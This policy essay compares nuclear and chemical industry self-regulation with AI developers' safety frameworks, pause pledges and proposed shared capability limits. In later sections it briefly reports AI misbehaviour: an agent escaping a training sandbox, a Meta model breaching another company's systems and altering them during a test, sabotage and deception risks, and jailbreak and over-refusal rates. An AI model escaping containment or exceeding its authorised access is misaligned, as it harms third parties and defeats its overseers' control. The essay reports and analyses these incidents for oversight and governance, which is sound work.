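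One chief executive described this to Rees as "management by embarrassment". Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that he always knew how his company's nuclear station was doing but was less sure about some of its coal plants.

This embarrassment happens in private. INPO used to send its inspection reports to the whole industry, but Rees found that it avoided blunt language in them because chief executives were nervous about the reports. INPO now gives the full report only to the plant's owner, and its former chief executive James Ellis believes this has made discussions more candid. OSHA instead publicized unsafe workplaces through press releases, but its inspectors have legal powers, while INPO's depend much more on plant staff being willing to talk.

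### When an operator ignores its grade

Poor grades also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own jointly, reads INPO's assessments and charges lower premiums to plants with top grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for damage to the plant itself. Only NEIL sells this cover, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. NEIL expects its customers to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight, so an operator that left INPO might soon be unable to run its reactors legally, though none has tried to leave.

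INPO can also suspend a member, though by 2007 it had never done so. It normally takes a dispute first to the company's chief executive and then to the company's board. If INPO finds a defect that the law requires the operator to report, it must make sure the NRC hears about the defect.

INPO used most of these methods at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and stern letters, and its president met the company's executives, but the plant did not improve enough. INPO's concerns then prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. INPO convened a panel of industry executives, which condemned the company's plan to restart the plant, and in 1988 several top managers lost their jobs.

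The industry remembers Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's power, but the case also shows how slow peer pressure can be. More than three years passed between the first reports and the change of management, and the reactors stopped only when the government ordered it.

### Paying for another company's accident

The Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, gives operators a financial stake in each other's safety. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance against harm to the public. If an accident does more damage, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. If that is not enough, each owner can owe up to 5 percent more, and Congress must then consider further relief. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the equal shares apply to every reactor of at least 100 megawatts, whatever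 its safety record.

Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage to the public. Insurance pays the first $500 million, and each reactor's owner pays about $47 million towards the rest. A company with ten reactors owes $474 million, even if the accident happened at a rival's plant.

The company that caused the accident pays the same $47 million per reactor as every other company. In the earlier model, a company with a single reactor has an s of only about 1 percent for this part of the harm. The Act therefore gives operators a reason to watch each other but little extra reason for a careless operator to be careful.

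Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, examined this weakness when the most an owner could owe was $5 million per reactor. They modelled how soon a utility would install a safety system that the regulator had ordered without setting a deadline. An average plant would install it after 3.81 years. Raising the maximum payment to $65 million would shorten the wait only slightly, to 3.58 years. If plants with the system also paid 30 percent less than the full $65 million, the wait would fall to 1.65 years. These figures depend on many assumptions, including that the system prevents a tenth of accidents, but the results give good reason for charging careless operators more than careful ones.

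The $5 million limit also suggests that Price-Anderson was not the main source of INPO's early influence. The limit still applied in 1987, when INPO was eight years old and well into its dispute with Peach Bottom. An accident would cost the plant's own owner far more. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while cleaning up the damaged reactor was estimated to cost $1 billion. Executives had much more to fear from an accident at their own plant, or from the closure of the whole industry, than from a bill for someone else's accident.

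### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began work. INPO reports that a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 percent of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation exposure and accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven.

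The worst nuclear plants improved most on at least one measure, the risk of an unplanned shutdown. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 study of how long reactors ran before such a shutdown. It found that the risk had been falling before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and fell faster afterwards, with the largest reductions at the plants where it had been highest. Effective pressure on the worst performers would produce this pattern. However, some of those plants may have had bad luck before 1979 and would have improved anyway.

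INPO was one of several changes. The NRC also reformed its oversight after Three Mile Island, and a joint research institute developed standard safety guidelines. The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012, which put more plants under experienced managers. Some states began rewarding utilities for keeping their reactors running, and the sale of reactors to competitive owners had a similar effect. Output had also been rising since the early 1970s, before INPO existed.

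Researchers can't easily separate these causes because every operator joined INPO, leaving no similar American reactors for comparison. The evidence that INPO helped comes mainly from cases such as Peach Bottom and from people in the industry. INPO probably made a real difference, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its size.

INPO also failed to prevent a serious lapse. In March 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking cooling water had badly corroded the top of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against the release of radiation. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. The NRC had allowed the plant to postpone the shutdown needed for an inspection. An NRC task force later found that the plant, the industry and the NRC had failed to review relevant operating experience properly. INPO then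 issued recommendations that, by its own account, every American plant carried out.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

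Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as pollution, accidents and employee safety. The codes required activities but not particular results. A company had to work continually on reducing waste, for example, but it chose its own target and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each year the company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member, but a decade into the programme it had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

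King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked by following 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these companies were members of Responsible Care, and by 1996, 160 were. Because the members were large, they owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox used the yearly reports of toxic emissions that plants must file with the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and branch of the industry. Members tended to be larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than comparable non-members.

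After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branch of the industry. The difference was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation, and was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself. That comparison is a weak test because few companies joined or left the programme during those years.

Comparing the years before and after 1990 gives somewhat stronger evidence. Non-members' yearly reductions in emissions became about 11 percentage points larger once Responsible Care began, while members' became only about 2 points larger. This difference-in-differences gap remains when each company is compared with itself over time, although the data cover only three years before the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have improved non members more than members, perhaps by drawing outside attention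 to them.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used pressures on a company's other plants to try to correct for the possibility that companies joined Responsible Care because they expected pollution to be unusually easy or hard to reduce. If local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. Its Louisiana plant then enters the programme for a reason unrelated to pollution in Louisiana.

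On average, they found no reduction in pollution intensity (emissions relative to plant size) at members' plants. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution intensity was 7 to 9 percent higher than it would have been outside the programme. Plants in the sample were reducing this kind of pollution by about 6 percent a year, so joining would have cancelled roughly a year's progress. The increase doesn't appear in every version, so the safest conclusion from the two studies is that Responsible Care did not make its members cleaner in its first decade.

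### Why careless firms might want to join

A programme that cannot keep out careless firms may attract them, a problem economists call adverse selection. A careless firm can improve its reputation by joining without becoming more careful, while a firm that can already prove it is careful gains little from membership.

The evidence for this in chemicals is mixed. The members that polluted more in 1990 may have joined the trade association long before Responsible Care existed, so the programme did not necessarily attract them. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 also polluted more than companies that stayed out, which fits the argument better. But the companies that left also polluted more than those that stayed out, and King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving.

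Membership can also make companies look alike, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". If one company responds to Bhopal by rebuilding its storage tanks and another does nothing, local residents, investors and regulators can see which one deserves more scrutiny. If both join the same programme and display its logo, the difference is harder to see, and the careless company faces less pressure.

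A weak industry code may also protect companies in court, even those that do little more than sign it. Courts often judge due care by what the rest of the industry does, so after an accident a company could point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

Companies can hide poor performance only if outsiders can't measure it. Government emissions data let researchers measure it in the chemical industry, but King and Lenox warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

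### Responsible Care after outside certification

The association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, later required independent certification. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's results cover only the period without this requirement, which they date to before 2002. King reports in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the industry also changed the programme's leadership and created a system to discipline and help members that broke the rules.

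King believes these changes had a good effect. He cites a 2005 study he co-wrote, which found that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. This is encouraging, but much less direct than a comparison of members' and non-members' emissions before and after certification began. He also reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. A program that only hid poor performance could do the same, so higher share prices are not evidence of cleaner plants.

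### What peer pressure needs in order to work

The table compares INPO with Responsible Care before outside certification.

| | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Members | All US nuclear operators | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 chemical companies |
| Who checked | A visiting team of about 20, every two years | The company itself, every year |
| Who saw the results | All operators' chief executives, and the insurer | The trade association |
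| Strongest threat | Loss of insurance, or a shutdown ordered by the NRC | Expulsion from the association |
| Change in performance | Large improvement, with INPO's share unknown | No faster than non-members |

These differences suggest that peers can raise the standards of the worst performers if firms share the losses from an accident, inspectors see what firms really do, members face a credible penalty, and a regulator backs the scheme. Two industries are too few to prove this, and there are objections to each condition.

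Shared losses are not enough to make companies discipline each other, because chemical companies had them too. Bhopal damaged every company's reputation, but a trade association can repair a reputation through advertising as well as through safer plants. Nuclear operators believed that another serious accident could close their industry, and advertising could not remove that danger. The threat of closure is weaker for an industry that people think they can't do without. Taylor and Wolak argue that this is one reason banks have not policed each other in the same way. Shared losses can even give firms a reason to hide each other's faults. INPO keeps its grades secret, even from people who live near a badly run plant.

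Good inspections require money, expertise and access to rivals' secrets. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, just under $1 million per reactor. Responsible Care's members owned about 1,200 plants in King and Lenox's sample, so inspecting each one every two years would have required about 600 inspections a year, compared with the 33 that American nuclear plants received in 2006. Secrecy is less of an obstacle in nuclear power because reactors use a small number of well-known designs. An oil regulator, by contrast, warned the National Commission that drilling companies might refuse to show competitors their technology. Inspectors from the same industry may also be too lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised some INPO inspections for a lack of rigour and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

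Competition law limits how far rival companies can jointly punish a competitor. The harshest penalties may also be too severe to use. INPO had never suspended a member by 2007, and the chemical association had never expelled one for breaking its codes. But a nuclear operator outside INPO would struggle to get insurance, while a chemical company outside its association could carry on much as before. The National Commission viewed Responsible Care more favorably, citing research suggesting that executives from leading firms pressed laggards at industry meetings. They may well have done so, but King and Lenox's results suggest that it did little to reduce emissions.

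A regulator can make the threat of a penalty credible, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom. But regulators may treat self-policing as a reason to do less themselves. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, and its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008. The government had also left coal ash to the electricity industry's voluntary plan, and that same year a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. King and Lenox suggest that independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups could provide some of the outside pressure instead, if they can find out how individual firms perform.

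In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, together with earlier and proposed ones, cut its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. It justifies the cut partly by the industry's improved performance. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) credits INPO, among others, with helping to keep that performance high independently of the NRC. If unplanned shutdowns and serious defects become more common at plants with poor INPO grades over the next few years, INPO probably depended on the NRC more than Morgan Lewis suggests, but outsiders would need to see the grades to find out.

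## Whether leading AI developers have raised the standards of others

Companies in nuclear power and chemicals set up industry bodies to improve safety. Some AI developers hope that one careful company can raise its rivals' standards by going first, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". If this works, the gaps between developers should shrink because the laggards raise their standards, not because the leaders lower theirs.

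### How a race to the top could work

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. When it rewrote the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that one aim had been to encourage other AI companies to introduce similar policies. It described a race to the top as one in which "different industry players are incentivized to improve, rather than weaken ...".

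Anthropic's original policy gave it a commercial reason to do safety work. If a new model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards in place before releasing it, so finishing the safety work sooner meant releasing the model sooner. If every leading developer had followed the same rule, they would have competed to solve safety problems as well as to build stronger models, and none would have lost ground to rivals by waiting.

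A leader could influence other developers in at least five ways:

- **Imitation.** Rivals copy a practice so that they don't look careless beside the leader.
- **Customers.** A business that gets a safety report from one developer asks the others for one too.
- **Staff.** Employees who change companies bring methods and expectations with them.
- **Shared methods.** Rivals can use published safety research without paying to develop it.
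- **Law.** Legislators turn the leader's practice into a duty for everyone.

There is little public evidence about whether customer demand has raised safety standards, and customers have more reason to demand protection against everyday errors than against catastrophes. Staff movement could even widen the gaps in standards between companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and if cautious researchers gather at the most cautious company, other companies lose the people who would have argued for more testing.

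Shared methods have had some effect on other developers. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It reports that some other companies have since built similar ones for biological weapons. Building a classifier takes more work than writing a policy, so these companies' classifiers are fairly good evidence of influence. However, Anthropic is judging its own influence and does not name the companies.

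### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the easiest practice to trace because they are public documents with dates. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic adopted it first, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Days after Google DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies at a government summit in Seoul each promised to publish one by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published a framework.

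The table gives the dates for seven of them and shows how many of nine common elements each framework contained in December 2025. The elements include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development.

| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic | Elements, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | 9 |
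| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | 9 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | 9 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 17 | 9 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 17 | 8 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 17 | 6 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks before companies committed to doing so at the 2024 Seoul summit, so they were plausibly following Anthropic's example. But METR was also promoting such frameworks to the whole industry, which may have influenced them. Anthropic says both companies followed "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took about eight.

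The last four companies in the table all published in the month of the deadline. If they had only been copying Anthropic, their dates would probably have been more spread out, so the summit seems to explain the timing. The content seems to have come from the early frameworks, without which governments would have had no ready format to ask for.

The EU's legal duties began only in August 2025, and California's later, too late to explain these first frameworks. Most of the influence ran from the frameworks to the laws. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Large developers in California must now publish a framework and comply with it, even if they would not have chosen to follow Anthropic. This legal requirement may be the most lasting result of going first, because a company can drop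 a voluntary practice at any time.

Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025. Eight of them, including Mistral and Z.ai, still had no safety framework ten months after the deadline. The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them.

The copies also vary in content. G42, an Emirati company, included all nine elements, but the Canadian developer Cohere included only four, and the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Korean company Naver five each. All 12 frameworks describe some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. The provisions most likely to delay a model or reveal a problem spread least. Only eight frameworks set conditions for halting development, and only seven say that the company will try to bring out a model's full abilities when testing it.

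The number of elements in a safety framework is a poor measure of its quality. Meta's framework had as many as Anthropic's in 2025, but the next AI Safety Index gave Meta's a C- and Anthropic's a B-. Cohere's framework covers malware and illegal discrimination more than catastrophes. A company can copy the form of a framework in a few weeks, but building up the staff and tests behind it takes much longer.

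### Whether the laggards caught up

Comparing successive editions of the AI Safety Index provides a broader test. The Future of Life Institute prints the letter grades from its winter 2025 edition beside those from summer 2026. Each letter covers a known range of scores (a D runs from 1.0 to just under 1.3), so the two grades limit how much each score could have changed. The figure for xAI uses xAI's exact winter score of 1.17.

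| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Possible change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | −0.03 to +0.36 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | −0.41 to −0.02 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | −0.28 to +0.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | +0.03 to +0.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | −0.41 to −0.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | −0.12 to +0.17 |
| xAI | D | F | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | −0.82 to −0.53 |

Mistral was not in the winter edition, and among the other lower-ranked companies, only Meta clearly improved. Anthropic's lead over DeepSeek grew from at most 1.7 points in winter to 2.19 in summer, and its lead over xAI grew by at least half a point. OpenAI's lower grade may reflect a tiny change, because its summer score was only 0.02 points below a C+.

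The two indicators the institute added between the editions can't plausibly explain the whole fall in DeepSeek's overall score. Both belong to the current harms domain, which makes up a sixth of that score. To lower the overall score by 0.53, they would have had to lower DeepSeek's grade in that domain by about 3.2 points, from roughly an A to the D- it received.

The panel also gained one reviewer. A stricter reviewer might have lowered every company's marks, but Meta's rose. xAI's fall is harder to interpret because it didn't return the survey, which could have lowered its marks in several domains. Reviewers may also expect more of every company as models become more powerful, in which case a company whose practices stayed the same would lose marks.

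Two editions about half a year apart are a short record, but they don't support the idea that developers in general are catching up with the leaders. Meta's improvement could reflect a race to the top, but it could also reflect the company's change of AI leadership and the arrival of new laws. The index itself may put pressure on companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an obvious interest in believing this, although more than half of the companies did take part.

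### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies can also copy one another in lowering safety standards. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

Many people read Anthropic's original policy as a firm promise to stop if it could not make a model safe enough. Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research group GovAI, found that it always contained an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a rival moving so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

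In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped the language that implied a pause and turned some of the most demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the safeguards it already had in place.

An appendix to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company will respond to its competitors. The first two promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace or dramatically speed up a top research team.

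| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
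| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

In the last case Anthropic would still be free to pause, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even where no promise applies. But this case matters most in a close race. Anthropic says it does not promise more because, if careful companies stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

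It gave three other reasons. Model tests had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak grounds for action by other companies or governments. National politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. A single company probably could not meet some of the strictest security standards without a government's help.

Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the rewritten policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had by then published a report on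 the risk that the model might sabotage its work. However, the old threshold would have required a full case that the company had dealt with such risks, while the new policy only recommends one.

The other companies also appear to have weakened their commitments. Meta promised in its earlier framework that "we will stop development" if a model posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce. The index's reviewers judged that Meta had since moved away from its pause commitments and that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its own. They found that OpenAI's revised framework allows the company to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do.

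OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so it can't have been following that rewrite, although Anthropic had already broadened its own exception. Google DeepMind and Meta published their latest frameworks in April 2026, two months after the rewrite. This order is consistent with developers copying each other's weaker promises, as players did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. But all four companies were under the same competitive pressure and could have reached the same decision separately.

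Critics disagree about how much harm this did. One of the index's reviewers argued that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers warned that if each company needs to be strict only when its competitors are, standards may fall across the whole industry. Williams and Freund also worried that others would use Anthropic's change as an excuse, but came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed the promise to match better safeguards and encouraged other companies to copy it.

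Conditional promises can in principle support high standards, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a front-runner slows down because it expects its rival to do the same. The result depends on what each company does when it can't tell how careful its rivals are. If two such developers each start with strict safeguards and relax them only on strong evidence that the other is careless, both stay strict. If they start with looser safeguards and tighten them only on strong evidence that the other is careful, both stay loose. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's change as a move from the first kind of rule to the second. The first kind helps only if companies follow it, and Williams and Freund doubted that they would.

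### Proposals for a shared limit

If competition is the main obstacle, developers could agree to slow down together. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. None offered to go first, and the Future of Life Institute notes that each would slow or pause only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and on terms that others could verify.

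OpenAI did pause alone in September, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment in which the company trained it. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A leading developer will therefore sometimes pause without waiting for its rivals, at least for 11 days and after something has gone wrong, though the pause pledges in safety frameworks were supposed to take effect before an accident.

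On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the proposal as a starting point for shared safety standards. The company argues that cautious developers would fall behind without shared rules.

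OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower perplexity is better. Developers also use a closely related measure, pretraining loss, which they calculate after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

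In the week before Altman and Brockman's proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based on loss and other measurements, and published the company's loss figures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, which developers rarely share, and offered to work on common measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit.

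One problem is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and receives feedback. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between those two models' losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

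Companies could also easily evade the limit by training a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without reducing its abilities. A limit on the first stage of training would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. He would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

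The two companies agree more than they disagree. Both accept common limits in principle, and neither wants to rely on loss alone. Altman and Brockman's proposal does not answer any of the harder questions: where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen to a company that did not.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration from November 2026, has similar gaps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and sets no common risk limits. Even a much stricter agreement would not bind Google, one of the three leading developers, unless Google signed it.

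Anthropic now hopes to raise other developers' standards more through law than by example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, outlines the legislation that Dario Amodei proposes. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, give outside evaluators placed in each company the same kind of access as employees, and set a speed limit to stop AI from taking over the work of building its successors. Such a law could also bind developers that ignore their rivals' example.

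### The Frontier Model Forum

The industry already has a body that could organise shared standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members exchange information about risks and work on common methods for testing models. The forum also set up a research fund that began with $10 million, about a tenth of what INPO spent in 2010.

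INPO's members had strong reasons to care about each other's accidents. Forum members have no known arrangement to pay for each other's accidents, though a public or political reaction might hurt them all. The US government's restrictions on powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 give the companies a common interest in how the government sees AI, but little reason to check whether the others are careless.

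The Forum is also not known to inspect its members as INPO does. Commercial secrecy is a serious obstacle to such inspections. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to study how far AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, mainly because it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But a company that hides such details from the public because competitors might read them would be very unlikely to show them to a visiting team of competitors' engineers.

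Independent inspectors would avoid part of this problem. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic announced a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents. If OpenAI and Google did the same, each company would have better evidence of how careful the others were, which Anthropic's conditional promises require.

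As far as is publicly known, the Forum has also never suspended or expelled a member. All four companies that weakened their pause pledges belong to it, so membership did not stop them. Its six members in 2025 did not include xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, the companies that failed the latest index, and it has no obvious way to make them join. In these respects it is much more like Responsible Care before outside certification than like INPO.

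A little evidence favours the Forum. Meta is the only member among the six lower-ranked companies in the index, and the only one of them whose grade clearly rose. The meetings and shared methods may have helped. A stronger version of the Forum could copy the nuclear operators' joint insurer. Trout proposes a jointly owned catastrophe insurer for AI developers, which would work in much the same way if it based premiums on independent evaluators' findings. A careless member would then pay more every year, and careful members would have a financial reason to object if the insurer did not charge it more.

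## Testing the explanations on Meta, xAI and Mistral

Meta, xAI and Mistral are hard to fit into any simple explanation of why safety practices differ. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index between winter 2025 and summer 2026, although its wealth and its founder's control hardly changed. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, even though its owner, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for more than a decade. Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI rules.

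Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth makes its progress look larger than it was. In winter Meta got a D, which means at least 1.0, and ranked below xAI, which was fourth with 1.17. Meta's winter score was therefore between 1.0 and 1.17, which would have been enough for fourth place in the summer, when the next company, Z.ai, scored 0.88. Meta's score did rise, by 0.15 to 0.32 points, but it would have gained two places without this rise because the companies just above it lost marks. xAI's score changed more, falling by 0.52 points.

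### What the three companies did in 2025 and 2026

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025 and then replaced the people who ran its AI work. Alexandr Wang, who had led the data company Scale AI, became chief AI officer and head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic about existential risk, left in November. The new team spent nine months rebuilding Meta's AI systems (Fortune, 2026) and launched a model called Muse Spark in April 2026.

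Meta published a new safety framework with the model and called it "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff normally test a version of each model without safeguards and rate its risk. If the model could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, Meta may release it only after adding safeguards and checking that they work. The chief AI officer approves releases and must give the director of alignment and risk enough staff, money and computing power, but the framework doesn't specify amounts.

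The table compares what the three companies reported about their flagship models, using evidence the Future of Life Institute collected up to June 2026.

| Danger | Muse Spark (Meta) | Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Knowledge tests and multi-step scientific tasks; rated high risk before safeguards | Knowledge and laboratory-protocol tests; no rating | Nothing reported |
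| Cyberattacks | Hacking challenges and social engineering; rated moderate | Two benchmarks; no rating | Nothing reported |
| Speeding up AI research | Research and engineering tasks; part of a "moderate or lower" rating for loss of control | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| Deception and similar behaviour | Several tests; part of the same rating | Two benchmarks; worse than the previous model | Nothing reported |

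Meta has kept publishing such reports. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a version that reasons for longer, and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) followed in July. On one test, attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers succeeded 25.2 percent of the time with the April model and 0.5 percent with the July one. The July model also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests (4.8 percent, down from 8.0), so the improvement did not come from refusing more of everything. Meta chose and ran most of these tests itself, but it also published some unflattering results, such as Muse Spark 1.1 wrongly refusing more harmless cybersecurity questions than any of the three rival models Meta tested.

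In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* quotes Meta blaming a configuration error by Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test. A Chinese news report, 界面's *Meta旗下AI模型据悉在网络安全测试期间黑入一家公司* (2026), identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and says it changed the other company's internal systems. The failure was serious, but it is poor evidence that Meta was behind its rivals in safety, because it was the third such incident at an AI developer within weeks, and Anthropic, which has the best safety grade, had also disclosed one.

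The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure that would stop a release if a model crossed a threshold in the company's safety framework. They gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs.

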